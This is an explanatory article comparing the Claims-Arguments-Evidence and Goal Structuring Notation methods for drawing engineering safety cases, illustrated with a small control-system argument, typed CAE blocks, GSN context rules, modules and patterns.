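# Claims-Arguments-Evidence and Goal Structuring Notation: How the Two Safety Case Notations Differ

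## What the two notations draw

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in aviation, rail, nuclear power and other industries write safety cases for the people who decide whether a system may go into service. The two main graphical notations for these arguments are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), developed by the London firm Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), developed by the University of York. A diagram in either notation has the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and test results, analyses and other records at the bottom, connected by arrows that show what supports what.

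Adelard's definition is a little stricter. In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra require the argument to be valid as well as convincing. They also limit the judgement of adequate safety to a particular use and environment, because a control system that is safe in one plant may be dangerous in another. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), the reference document for GSN, uses the wider term "assurance case", which also covers arguments about security and other properties. A safety case is an assurance case concerned with safety.

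### Why engineers draw the argument

For a long time a developer could satisfy a regulator by following a prescriptive code, which leaves the argument for safety unstated. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, gives the example of DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft. They list 71 objectives for the most critical software but do not explicitly explain why meeting them makes the software good enough. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, describes a marked shift in Europe, where developers and operators now have to construct the argument themselves.

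The opposite fault is evidence that nobody explains. SCSC describes projects that present collections of safety reports to certification authorities without coherently explaining what the reports demonstrate. Holloway writes in *Safety Case Notations* that an argument should convince no one unless adequate evidence supports it, and that evidence needs an argument to explain it.

An author can write a whole safety case in prose. The reason to draw it is that many people have to read, challenge and maintain the same argument, including developers, engineers, independent assessors and certification authorities. SCSC, which promotes GSN, claims that an explicit structure helps all of them understand the argument, and so improves the debate and shortens the time to agreement. It also says that a GSN diagram only records what its author asserts and does not make the argument true. Hawkins (2025),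 also from York, argues in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that better process would improve safety cases more than new notations and tools would. The choice between CAE and GSN therefore probably has a limited effect on the quality of a safety case.

### The elements of CAE

Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* defines the three elements that give the notation its name. A claim is a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". It may also include text explaining its terms and scope. An item of evidence is a pointer to a record, such as a hardware reliability analysis, which the node usually summarises and links to.

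In CAE, the argument node sits between a claim and its support. Adelard describes it as the place to state the approach taken ("argue by considering safety of subsystems") and calls it optional, though often good practice. According to Rushby, the node usually also contains the justification, which explains why the support is enough for the claim.

A CAE step can also have a side-claim, which is a further claim that must hold for the step to be sound. Adelard calls this a side-warrant. For example, an engineer might argue that part of an aircraft is safe because it is safe on the ground, in the air and in transition between them. The side-claim is that the aircraft has no other mode of operation. Like any other claim, it eventually needs its own support. Adelard has sorted the most common kinds of step into five standard types, called CAE blocks.

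For both notations, "reasoning step" here means a step from sub-claims to the claim they support, and "evidential step" means a step from an item of evidence to a claim.

### The elements of GSN

GSN has six core elements, and SCSC fixes the shape of each and the grammar of its text. A goal is a rectangle containing one claim, written as a full sentence. A solution is a circle that refers to an item of evidence. It makes no claim, so its text is a noun phrase, such as "Fault Tree for Hazard H1". A strategy is a parallelogram that describes how a group of sub-goals supports the goal above. SCSC compares it to the remark a mathematician writes between two lines of working, such as "divide both sides by y". Removing the remark leaves the working intact, and an author may likewise leave out a strategy.

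The other three elements provide background for the argument. Context gives a definition, a scope or a reference document. An assumption, an oval marked A, is a statement deliberately left unsupported. A justification, an oval marked J, gives the rationale for a goal or strategy. Context and assumptions apply to everything below the node they are attached to, so they don't have to be repeated. A justification applies only to its own node.

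Two kinds of link join these elements. SupportedBy, a line with a solid arrowhead, may run from a goal to another goal, a strategy or a solution, and from a strategy to a goal. InContextOf, with a hollow arrowhead, runs from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. A solution can therefore support only a goal, not a strategy, and cannot have a context or an assumption attached to it. Rushby considers the two arrowheads redundant because the type of node at the far end already determines the kind of link. He also notes that arrows in GSN point down from a goal to its support, while those in CAE point up from the support to the claim.

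When lines link goal G1 to goals G2 and G3 beneath it, the author asserts that the truth of both is enough to establish G1. SCSC treats the two links as one indivisible inference, so neither link represents a separate share of the support. Adding a strategy between the goals describes that inference without changing the assertion. If a goal has two strategies under it, the argument needs both. Extensions to this core notation cover reusable argument patterns and separate modules for large cases.

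| What the element holds | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that can be true or false | Claim | Goal |
| How the support bears on the claim | Argument node | Strategy |
| A pointer to a test result, analysis or record | Evidence | Solution |
| Definitions, scope, reference documents | Text within the claim | Context |
| A condition on which a step depends | Side-claim, to be supported | Assumption, left unsupported |
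| The reason why a step is acceptable | Text within the argument node | Justification |

The top three rows match closely. Adelard sells ASCE, a tool for drawing both notations, and its *Goal structuring notation* uses the same five example sentences for goals that the firm uses for claims in CAE. The lower rows match less well because GSN has separate shapes for material that a CAE author mostly writes inside the main elements.

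### Where the notations came from

Both notations took shape in the 1990s and owe much to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who published *The Uses of Argument* in 1958. Bishop and colleagues trace Adelard's approach to Toulmin and to the firm's experience with real safety cases, including work in the 1980s on the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station. York's notation came out of the ASAM-II research project in the early 1990s, and SCSC names Toulmin as a strong influence on it, alongside methods that derive a system's requirements from its goals. Toulmin divided an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, a warrant that justifies inferring the claim from the grounds, and backing that supports the warrant. For example, if the claim is that a valve will close in time, the grounds are bench tests, the warrant is that such tests predict how valves behave in the plant, and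 the backing is the work that validated the tests. In CAE, evidence corresponds to the grounds, and the argument node combines warrant and backing. In GSN, a goal is the claim, while strategies, sub-goals and solutions relate more loosely to warrants and grounds.

Bishop and colleagues like Toulmin's scheme because it follows the way engineers actually argue, but Rushby calls its influence unfortunate. Toulmin had in mind fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises. His scheme gives up the principle, which Rushby wants to keep, that a reader can check the form of an argument separately from its subject matter.

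### The control-system example

A small argument from the GSN standard shows how the elements are used. It concerns an imaginary control system about which almost nothing else is known. Rushby reproduces the diagram from an earlier edition of the standard. Its nodes are listed below, where G is a goal, S a strategy, Sn a solution, C a context, A an assumption and J a justification.

- G1: the control system is acceptably safe to operate. Context: its operating role (C1) and its definition (C2).
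  - G2: all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated. This branch also has the tolerability targets (C3), the list of hazards from a functional hazard analysis (C4) and the assumption that all hazards have been identified (A1).
    - S1: argument over each identified hazard.
      - G4: hazard H1 has been eliminated. Sn1: formal verification.
      - G5: the probability of hazard H2 is below one in a million per year. Sn2: fault tree analysis.
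      - G6: the probability of hazard H3 is below one in a thousand per year. Sn2 again.
  - G3: the software was developed to a safety integrity level appropriate to the hazards. This branch also has the guidelines for those levels (C5), the software hazards (C6) and the justification that the apportionment of levels is correct and complete (J1).
    - S2: argument over the levels allocated to the primary and secondary elements.
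      - G7: the primary protection system was developed to level 4. Sn3: process evidence.
      - G8: the secondary protection system was developed to level 2. Sn4: process evidence.

The hazard branch depends on three standard engineering methods. A functional hazard analysis identifies the harm that would follow if each of a system's intended functions failed. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a design or program has a stated property. In a fault tree analysis, the engineer starts from the unwanted event, works back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and combines their probabilities. Suppose H2 can occur only if two independent parts fail in the same year, one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 2,000. The probabilities multiply to 1 in 2 million. If either failure alone could cause H2, the probabilities would roughly add, and the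 total would be far above the limit.

Holloway sets out a close variant of the argument in words and makes it clearer why H2 has to be a thousand times rarer than H3. In that variant, H2 is a catastrophic hazard and H3 is a major one, and the two figures are the highest probabilities that the tolerability targets allow for those classes.

The other branch is about protection systems, which step in when something goes wrong. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counts a control system as safety-related if, among other things, its functions significantly reduce the risk of a hazard and help bring the overall risk down to a tolerable level. A safety integrity level (SIL) grades how dependable such a function has to be, on a scale from 1 to 4 (the most demanding) defined in the international standard IEC 61508. Engineers cannot readily measure very low failure rates in software, so a higher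 SIL for software means a more rigorous development process. The solutions under G7 and G8 are therefore records of process, not test results.

This layout lets a reader see which parts of the argument to challenge. SCSC suggests asking whether levels 4 and 2 are appropriate to the hazards, which could oblige the author to justify the allocation. J1 in the older diagram would hardly answer that question, since it only repeats the claim that the apportionment is correct.

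### The same argument in CAE

Rushby rewrites the example as a series of written steps, each with its justification, and treats this form as equivalent to a CAE diagram. His version of the reasoning steps looks like this when redrawn in CAE.

- Claim: the control system is acceptably safe to operate.
  - Argument: hazards of the system and of its software are the only ones that bear on safety, and development to a suitable SIL mitigates the software hazards.
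  - Sub-claim: all hazards have been eliminated or adequately mitigated.
    - Argument: take each hazard in turn; the regulations of the field show why these probabilities are low enough for hazards of this severity.
    - Side-claim: H1, H2 and H3 are the only system hazards, and the worst-case severities of H2 and H3 are as stated. Evidence: the hazard analysis.
    - Sub-claims: the same three as G4, G5 and G6.
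  - Sub-claim: the software was developed to a SIL appropriate to the hazards.
    - Argument: why levels 4 and 2 suit the severities of these hazards.
    - Side-claim: the developers have identified every software hazard and assigned its severity. Evidence: the software hazard analysis.
    - Sub-claims: the same two as G7 and G8.

Each of the five lowest sub-claims then rests on the same evidence as before, through its own argument node. In the node above the formal verification, for example, Rushby explains why the proof is credible and how the formal text relates to the real system. His justifications are placeholders, and he expects a real case to contain much fuller ones.

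The eight main claims are the same in both versions, but the material around them differs. In the GSN version, G1 is directly above G2 and G3 with no strategy between them. The CAE version has a sentence there, which a reviewer can dispute. Assumption A1, which GSN marks as unsupported, is now a side-claim supported by a hazard analysis. The content of the six context nodes is now in the wording of the claims. A GSN author could have drawn much of this too, by adding a strategy under G1 and turning A1 into a goal.

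### Trees and graphs

A common mistake is to contrast CAE with GSN as a tree with a graph. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) draws this contrast, describing CAE as a rigid hierarchy of parents and children that limits the sharing of nodes, and GSN as a graph in which anyone checking a case has to handle shared nodes and cycles.

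SCSC defines a GSN goal structure as a directed acyclic graph, which means that its links have a direction and never lead back to where they started. No goal can therefore support itself, even indirectly. A goal or solution may support more than one goal, as Sn2 does in the example. Rushby says that a CAE argument need not be a tree either, because one sub-claim or item of evidence may support more than one step. A loop would make the argument circular in either notation. Ikhwantri and Marijan themselves call an assurance case a type of directed acyclic graph later in their paper.

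Their data do not show GSN authors using the freedom much either. A tree has one fewer link than nodes, and sharing a node adds links. Two of the seven human-written GSN cases in their collection average 11.5 nodes and 10.5 links, and the other five average 24.2 nodes and 22.4 links, which is no more links than trees of those sizes would have. Seven cases are very few, though, and a missing link in one diagram can offset the extra link from a shared node in another when the counts are averaged.

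A shared node shows a reviewer which claims depend on the same evidence. If the fault tree analysis in the example is wrong, the claims about H2 and H3 both lose their support. If the diagram had to be a tree, the author would need to draw the analysis twice, and a reader could mistake the copies for independent evidence.

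## The case for CAE: a typed and justified step

The case for CAE starts with the individual step, because one unsound step near the top of an argument leaves the main claim without support, however good the evidence is further down. Robin Bloomfield, Peter Bishop and Kateryna Netkachova at Adelard, and John Rushby at the American research institute SRI International, therefore want a reviewer to see what type of step each one is, why its support is enough, and what else has to be true for it to work.

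The control-system example contains a step that needs this treatment. Its GSN diagram has nothing between G1, the claim that the control system is acceptably safe, and the two goals below it. When Rushby wrote the argument out step by step, he noticed that these goals are different kinds of claim, G2 about hazards and G3 about how the developers built the software. He suspects that the software matters because it helps to control H2 and H3. If so, the claims about integrity levels belong with the fault tree analysis, which has to assume some failure rate for the software. His revised version drops G3 and puts the claims about the three hazards directly under G1. Developing the primary software to level 4 becomes a condition for accepting the fault tree figure for H2. Rushby can only guess at the design, because the example doesn't describe the system. An author required to justify the step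 would have had to establish whether the software matters for this reason.

### Three versions of CAE

People use the name CAE for three methods, which demand different amounts of work from an author.

Plain CAE is the notation Adelard describes on its website. The argument node may hold any text. The author may leave the node out and link a sub-claim directly to the claim if the approach is straightforward or the intended readers understand it well. A plain CAE diagram can therefore have the same empty space under G1 as the GSN diagram.

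CAE with blocks is stricter. *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases* (Bloomfield and Netkachova, 2014) introduced standard types of step drawn from real cases. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Building Blocks* (Netkachova, Netkachov and Bloomfield, 2015) describes the side-claim as an enhancement to "classical" CAE and gives rules for connecting the nodes. A claim may connect only to argument nodes, only one argument node may support it, and every argument node needs at least one sub-claim or item of evidence beneath it. A direct link between two claims is therefore an error that software can find.

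Assurance 2.0 keeps the blocks and adds requirements. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want steps to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the claim must be true if everything supporting it is true, though not everyone in the field accepts this demand. They also want a documented search for defeaters, which are stated reasons to doubt a claim, a step or an item of evidence. In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) include a written justification in each step and tell authors to flag any step that is not deductive.

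Much of the praise for CAE applies to the versions that use blocks. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) credits CAE with a standardised format that is easier to assess, but the cases it discusses use blocks to connect their claims. Plain CAE standardises little more than the kinds of node. Rushby says that CAE stresses justification more than GSN does, but he is referring to the methods used with the notations. An author can draw a correct plain CAE diagram without justifying anything. Only the two stricter versions give every reasoning step a known type and a standard place for its conditions. The idea that a finished argument should read as an informal proof is specific to Assurance 2.0.

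### The parts of a block

Rushby draws the generic block with six parts. The hazard step in the CAE version of the control-system example has four: a claim, three sub-claims about H1, H2 and H3, an argument node and a side-claim. The other two, backing and system information, are optional. Backing gives grounds for trusting this kind of reasoning, such as the hazard analysis method's record on similar systems. System information here would be a description of the control system and its operating role.

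Rushby interprets backing and system information as material that raises a reader's confidence in the step. The conclusion does not depend on them as it does on the sub-claims and the side-claim. Netkachova and colleagues leave both out of their diagrams of the blocks. In Assurance 2.0, the written justification may instead cite a "theory", a self-contained technical account of a method or subsystem that many safety cases can share.

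Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a side-claim is logically one more sub-claim, since the claim follows only if the sub-claims and the side-claim are all true. They draw it in a different place and colour because it has a different role. The three sub-claims above are about individual hazards, while the side-claim is about whether the list of hazards is right. A reviewer can accept every result about H1, H2 and H3 and still reject the step because the list is too short. In some arguments the other sub-claims don't make sense without the side-claim. For example, a claim about the ratio x/y means nothing if y might be zero.

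### The five types of step

Netkachova and colleagues reviewed cases from the defence, medical, financial and nuclear sectors and report that five types of step captured most of what the cases expressed. The last column of the table below gives the condition a reviewer has to check for each type. For the first four types, this condition is the subject of the side-claim.

| Type | What the author does | Example | What has to hold |
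|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Splits some aspect of the claim into parts | A system is secure because it has confidentiality, integrity and availability | The parts are complete and together imply the claim |
| Substitution | Moves from one object or property to an equivalent one | A system has a property because a model of it has that property | The model and the system are equivalent in the respect that matters |
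| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "Safe" becomes a limit on the probability of each kind of loss | The precise claim is an acceptable reading of the vague one |
| Calculation | Computes or proves a value from other values | Average retrieval time follows from the cache time, the memory time and the share of requests that the cache can answer | The formula is right for this system |
| Evidence incorporation | Attaches a record to a claim that it directly supports | A test report supports the claim that the tests reached the required coverage | The record really does show what the claim states |

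Assurance 2.0 deliberately keeps the evidence type narrow. The claim directly above an item of evidence should state only what somebody measured, for example that the tests covered the code to a given standard without finding faults. The developer usually wants to know something else, such as whether the program contains code that can never run. Bloomfield and Rushby put a substitution step between the measured claim and the one the developer needs, so the safety case author has to explain how the measurement bears on the developer's question.

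In the control-system example, the GSN diagram has one line from "hazard H1 has been eliminated" to the formal verification. If the proof is about a model of the system, it directly supports a claim about the model. CAE then requires a substitution step to get to the claim about the system, with a side-claim that the model and the system match. If the installed software differs from the model, the claim about H1 may be false even though the proof is correct. The fault tree analysis also involves a calculation, and wherever it multiplies failure probabilities, a natural side-claim is that the failures are independent.

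### Decomposition worked through

Rushby's example of decomposition is a system that has to meet a time limit of 10 ms. It has three subsystems, with limits of 3, 4 and 2 ms. These add up to 9 ms, which seems to leave a margin, but the total also depends on how the subsystems are joined. Suppose they run one after another, each runs once, and passing the work between them takes h ms in all. The longest possible time is then

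3 + 4 + 2 + h = 9 + h ms,

and the claim holds only if h is at most 1. With two handovers of 0.6 ms each, the total can reach 10.2 ms. The system then breaks its limit even though every subsystem keeps to its own. If the second subsystem sometimes has to run twice, the total can reach 13 ms before counting any handovers.

A suitable side-claim would be that each subsystem runs once, in sequence, and that the handovers take no more than 1 ms in total. This claim needs separate evidence, perhaps a timing analysis of the software that schedules the subsystems. Even thorough test reports on the three subsystems could not supply that evidence.

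In the timing example each subsystem has a different limit. Authors often use a simpler form, in which they claim the same property P for a whole system X and for each of its parts. Netkachova and colleagues write the side-claim for this form as two conditions:

X = X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₙ, and

if P(X₁), P(X₂), …, P(Xₙ) are all true, then P(X) is true.

The first condition is that the list of parts is complete. The second is that the property carries over from the parts to the whole, which only some properties do. Rushby accepts that an author might show that a program raises no runtime exceptions by showing it for each component. But even with a complete list of parts, nobody can show that an aircraft is safe by showing that each part is safe. Engines and wings that are sound on their own can make a dangerous aircraft if the engines are too heavy for the wings.

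For this reason Rushby considers decomposition in general too broad to be a useful block. Adelard divides it into narrower kinds, according to what the author splits: the components, the property, the environment, the functions, the operating modes, the configurations or the phases of the system's life. The reviewer can check each kind for a different omission. For example, a claim that a nuclear reactor is safe over its lifetime needs sub-claims about both its operation and its disposal. Adelard also has an architectural kind, which partly solves the aircraft problem. In this kind, the author adds sub-claims about the design as a whole, for instance that a fault in one component cannot spread to the others, and the claims about individual components can then rely on them.

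### What authors and reviewers are supposed to gain

An author who can write anything in an argument node has to decide what to do next at every point. Netkachova and colleagues replace that decision with an easier question, "which block is best to use?", and provide a drawing of a hand printed with hints for answering it. Their software then fills in much of the wording of the sub-claims and side-claim.

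Asking for a step's type is useful even when no type fits well. Hazards and a development method are not parts of any one thing, so the step from G2 and G3 to G1 is not a decomposition, although it looks like one. An author who tried to choose a type would probably have noticed the problem Rushby found. One repair would be to divide the hazards into system and software hazards, and bring in the integrity levels one step lower, as the means of controlling the software hazards.

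A CAE block gives reviewers a list of conditions to check. Rushby thinks this works because a block covers only one step. Both CAE and GSN also have templates for complete arguments, but he finds it much harder to say precisely when a template applies.

Finally, the side-claim makes gaps visible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a claim that a test process is sound. It has three sub-claims: the test procedure is sound, the developers tested the actual software, and the test oracle (the means of judging whether a test result is correct) is sound. All three could be true and the process could still be unsound for a fourth reason. The side-claim is that no such reason exists, and until somebody supports it, the diagram has a visible gap. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using a placeholder side-claim, such as "something missing here", for a step that the author cannot yet complete. The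 author can then work on the rest of the case, and the unsupported node remains as a reminder.

Assurance 2.0 applies the same discipline to evidence. Suppose the evidence e for the claim c, that the oracle is sound, is that it performed well against the previous version of the system. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One popular measure of this is

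[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)].

If a sound oracle had a 0.9 chance of performing well and an unsound one 0.1, the measure would be 0.8. But if the requirements have changed since the previous version, good performance on the old requirements does not show how the oracle handles the new ones. The evidence is then equally likely whether or not the oracle is sound, so the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend putting numbers on these judgements, and think "low", "medium" and "high" are enough to identify such uninformative evidence.

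These gains are plausible, but the people who report them also developed the method. In 2014 Bloomfield and Netkachova wrote that blocks "might" increase the precision and efficiency of claims. Adelard's *ASCE 5.1 datasheet* repeats the statement without the "might". Netkachova and colleagues had used their prototype on several projects, including drafting guidance for the International Atomic Energy Agency and teaching a master's course, and concluded from this experience that the blocks were useful. They do not compare the results with cases written without blocks. The case for typed steps therefore depends mostly on examples like the 10 ms system, where anyone can see how a missing condition affects the conclusion.

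### Objections

Side-claims add work because each one needs support, which may require further steps with side-claims of their own. Even Adelard doesn't always write them. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, a report for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, say they often omit side-claims to keep an outline concise, though a real case would have to include and justify them. Other users also simplify the method. *Justifying the Dependability and Security of Business-Critical Blockchain-based Applications* (2021) uses three types of step and adds a further sub-claim to a decomposition only when the decomposition's validity "is not trivial". *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) relies mainly on decomposition and substitution.

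Defenders of blocks reply that software can write the standard text of a side-claim, that authors can leave steps incomplete early in a project, and that different cases can reuse the same theory. The software saves little work, because most of the work is in supporting a side-claim, not wording it. Reuse should save more, but only once somebody has written and checked the theories. The author may be the wrong person to decide which side-claims are trivial enough to skip, because the step to 10 ms looks trivial to someone who has just added 3, 4 and 2.

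Rushby makes a narrower complaint about Adelard's kinds of decomposition. He was surprised to find none for hazards, although taking the hazards one by one is among the most common ways to structure a safety argument. He wonders whether Adelard counts it as a decomposition of the environment. The general type does cover it, and Bloomfield and Rushby's 2020 paper includes hazards, along with components, among the things an author might list, with evidence that the list is complete. But the omission still matters because, as Rushby says, the argument also has to deal with hazards in combination. The control-system example has no claim about H2 and H3 occurring together, and the side-claim that there are no other hazards doesn't provide one. A hazard block with that condition built in would have prompted the author to add it.

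A more serious worry is that an author may name the type of step instead of justifying it. An author can write "decomposition by component" in the argument node, accept the side-claim that the software proposes, and produce a correctly formed block without thinking about the step. Some published diagrams come close to this. Rushby reproduces one from Harmonics, a European research project, in which an argument node contains only the words "Decomposition by testing tools". The side-claim lists the tools, but nothing in the diagram explains why they are the right ones. The project's report does call the diagram a sketch and says that its side-claims need further work.

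Software is of limited help here because most tools check the structure of a case and not the meaning of its sentences, as Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024) observe in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*. Their example is an Assurance 2.0 diagram of the argument that a student called Tim is a safe person to drive a friend to a football game. It has claims about Tim with evidence beneath them, but no claim about the condition of his car. Their own tool records the object, property and environment in each claim, then uses automated reasoning to look for inconsistencies between claims.

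Assurance 2.0 addresses this worry directly by requiring a written justification as well as a type, which gives a reviewer grounds to send back a node that contains only a label. The requirement cannot ensure that the justification is good. For reasoning steps, Bloomfield and Rushby still rely on a person to read the justification and object if it is weak.

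## The case for GSN: goals, strategies and context in one picture

Reviewers have to find a step in the argument before they can judge it, and in many safety cases finding it is hard. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group, which maintains the GSN standard, reports that people who regularly review and accept safety cases struggle to work out what the argument is, and compares their task to "industrial archaeology". Reviewers can then spend several rounds of comments on presentation before anyone discusses whether the system is safe. The case for GSN starts from this problem. Tim Kelly, Richard Hawkins and Ibrahim Habli, who all contributed to the standard, want everyone involved to see what an author claims, and in what context, before they argue about whether the claim is true.

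SCSC divides a review into four steps. Reviewers first check that they understand the argument, then look for faults of form such as circular reasoning, then ask whether the author has explained enough, and only then criticise the reasoning. The order matters because reviewers may otherwise mistake an unclear argument for a weak one. CAE blocks mostly help with the last step. GSN's supporters put more weight on the earlier steps because most reviewers know the system less well than the author does, and justifying each step of the argument does little to help a reviewer who has lost track of it.

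The layout follows from this aim. Context, assumptions and justifications go to the left and right of the claims, so readers can follow the argument downwards and find its setting on either side. The text of each node also has to be short. SCSC warns against the "essay in the box", a node that contains a summary of the argument. Such a node usually makes several claims, and the goals below it cannot properly support them all.

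### How far a context reaches

A plain tree of claims and evidence can show what supports what. GSN mainly adds the setting in which each claim holds, with rules for how far that setting extends. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* describes claim trees as a simplified version of GSN. The rules below come from Version 3 of the standard (2021), which appears to be the latest.

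A context limits what its goal claims, so it also limits what counts as support for that goal. Suppose C1, the operating role of the control system, says that the system runs day and night. In the fault tree calculation given earlier, hazard H2 needed two independent failures, with yearly probabilities of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, and came out at 1 in 2 million. Now suppose the analyst had assumed eight hours of use a day. If failures are proportional to running time, each part is three times as likely to fail in a year of continuous use, and the probability of H2 becomes

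3/1,000 × 3/2,000 = 4.5 in a million.

That is well above G5's limit of one in a million. The analyst calculated correctly, but for a system that is idle for most of the day. C1 applies to G5 even though it is attached to G1, two levels up, so a reviewer can reject the evidence for not matching C1.

Assumptions carry down in the same way. If the author attaches assumption A1, that all hazards have been identified, to strategy S1, the three claims about individual hazards establish G2 only if A1 is true. A justification does not carry down, because it does not change the meaning of the claim. For example, a justification for addressing the hazards one at a time does not justify trusting the fault tree below. An author who needs the same justification elsewhere has to link to it or write it again.

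Inherited definitions also help a reviewer notice when the subject of an argument changes. SCSC warns that a word like "software" can shift in meaning from one level to the next and leave part of the higher claim without support. The control-system example may have this fault. G3 is about the software in the control system, but the goals that support it, G7 and G8, are only about the primary and secondary protection systems. C2, which defines the control system, should show whether it contains any other software. If it does, G7 and G8 don't fully support G3.

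### Kelly's six steps, applied to the hazard branch

Kelly described a six-step method for building a GSN argument in his doctoral thesis at York. SCSC illustrates the method with a factory press, but the hazard branch of the control-system example illustrates it just as well. The wording of its nodes comes from Origin Consulting's *GSN Community Standard Version 1* (2011).

1. **Identify the goal.** G2 claims that "all identified hazards have been eliminated or sufficiently mitigated". An author should start with the objective and not with a means of achieving it. "Interlocks fitted to machinery" would be a poor starting point, because the reader first needs to know which risk the interlocks reduce.
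2. **State the basis of the goal.** The author looks for terms that a reader might not understand in the same way. "Sufficiently mitigated" needs the tolerability targets (C3), and "identified hazards" needs the list from the functional hazard analysis (C4). The control system itself needs no new definition, because C2 still applies.
3. **Choose a strategy.** The author asks what statements would convince the reader that the goal is true. S1, "argument over each identified hazard", divides the claim into smaller ones. Another common strategy is to restate the claim in terms closer to the available evidence. The strategy should only describe the approach. If the author wrote there that interlocks control every hazard, this would be a claim in the wrong place, and the argument below would probably never support it.
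4. **State the basis of the strategy.** Going through the list works only if the list is complete, which is why the author needs A1. A justification belongs here too if readers are likely to doubt the approach. An author who stopped to think at this point might also notice the gap that Rushby found, that nothing in the argument deals with hazards in combination.
5. **Elaborate the strategy.** The author now writes one goal for each hazard in C4, which gives G4, G5 and G6. A reviewer can check this step by counting. Each new goal then goes through the same steps, starting with the first.
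6. **Attach solutions.** Once a claim is simple enough for evidence to support it directly, the author adds a reference to that evidence. G4 gets the formal verification, and G5 and G6 get the fault tree analysis.

SCSC currently recommends that the goal directly above a solution state a property of the evidence itself, and that the solution point to the relevant section rather than a whole document. This would change the last step slightly. G5 would have another goal under it, claiming that the analysis calculates a probability of 1 in 2 million for H2, and the solution would point to the pages on H2. This is close to the narrow evidence step in Assurance 2.0, but SCSC offers it as guidance, so an author can ignore it and still draw correct GSN.

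The method also covers evidence that turns out to be too weak, which SCSC says often happens partway down the diagram. Suppose the fault tree gives H2 a probability of 1 in 500,000. If no better evidence exists, the author has to weaken G5 to match and then work back up. The new figure misses the target in C3, so G2 is no longer true as written, and G1 loses its support. The author then has to change the system or claim less for it.

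A team that already has test reports but no argument can build one from the bottom up, by identifying the claim each report supports and then combining those claims into larger ones. SCSC recommends this only to people with GSN experience, because it takes skill to see which small claims will lead towards the main one.

### Modules: an argument split between teams

Large systems have many suppliers, and the company at the top may not be able to write the whole argument, or even see it. In GSN, the companies can divide the argument into modules. Each module has an interface, which lists the claims that other modules can use, the claims that rely on other modules for support, and the context of both. A contract records how a claim available from one module supports a claim in another.

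Suppose an outside supplier builds the primary protection system. The main developer writes G7, that this system was developed to level 4, and marks it as needing support by contract. The supplier's module offers the claim that version 4 of its product was developed to that level. To join them, SCSC tells authors to

- match the goals,
- check that their contexts are consistent,
- check that everything they refer to in the other module exists, and
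- check that the support is sufficient.

The goals match here. But if the plant will install version 5 according to the developer's context, the contract fails the second check, however good the evidence for version 4 is.

SCSC gives the example of a goal that requires a property to hold seven days a week, supported by a goal in another module whose context limits it to Monday to Friday. Neither module contains a mistake, and the fault appears only when someone compares the contexts. An interface therefore has to list every context that applies to a goal, including those inherited from higher up in its module. SCSC also mentions a subtler mismatch, in which engineers tested on a processor whose speed differed from that of the product's processor.

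Contracts let a developer write the upper part of an argument before choosing a supplier, and replace the supplier later without rewriting everything. They also let a supplier keep its reasoning secret by publishing only the interface. This secrecy works against the main reason for drawing an argument, which is to let other people challenge it. Someone who sees only the interface has to trust that it matches the module behind it, and SCSC makes the module's author responsible for ensuring that it does. A supplier can also share the full argument for information. A regulator would have good reason to insist on this for G7, because the protection system may be what keeps a catastrophic hazard rare.

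### Patterns, and how they differ from CAE blocks

Many safety arguments have the same structure. A GSN pattern records that structure once, with slots for the details of a particular system. Extra symbols mark parts to repeat, optional parts, and choices such as "1 of 3" supporting goals. The diagram also needs a written description, for which SCSC lists twelve topics, including when the pattern applies, what work remains after using it, and common mistakes in its use.

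One of SCSC's examples is a pattern for software, with slots for the software, the larger system, each hazard and each way the software might contribute to that hazard. Its top goal is that the software is acceptably safe to operate within the system. Below that, the argument addresses each hazard the software may contribute to, and then each contribution to that hazard.

SCSC fills the slots from a table, which lists two hazards for an engine's fuel control software. The software could contribute to fuel starvation in three ways (through its management of fuel distribution, the pump and the cut-off valve) and to fuel exhaustion in two (through monitoring and jettison). The pattern therefore produces two goals about hazards and five about contributions. It also produces a goal for each hazard with the claim that the list of contributions is complete and correct. The argument for that claim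 is in a separate module.

The author can draw all of these goals or publish the pattern with the table beside it, which SCSC calls a template. The table for the aircraft's brake software still lists the contributions as "TBD", which SCSC accepts in a draft but not in a published argument.

This pattern would have helped with the control-system example, where Rushby had to guess how the software related to the hazards. An author filling in the pattern for the primary protection software would have had to name the hazards it may contribute to, such as H2, and say how. Omitting the connection would have left a slot empty.

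A CAE block might also have exposed the problem, but blocks are more general. A block contains nothing specific to software or engines, so the same decomposition block works for hazards, subsystems or periods of a reactor's life. A GSN pattern covers many steps and draws on the experience of people who knew that an argument about software should go through the software's contributions to hazards. A pattern is therefore more useful than a block to a beginner in that field, but it is no use in other fields.

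Misusing a CAE block produces one bad step, whereas a goal missing from a GSN pattern will also be missing from every case that copies the pattern. Rushby fairly points out that it is hard to say when a whole template applies. The pattern's written description only partly solves this, because an author in a hurry can copy the diagram and skip the text. A team could combine the two ideas by checking each step of a pattern against the conditions for the matching CAE block once, before anyone reuses the pattern.

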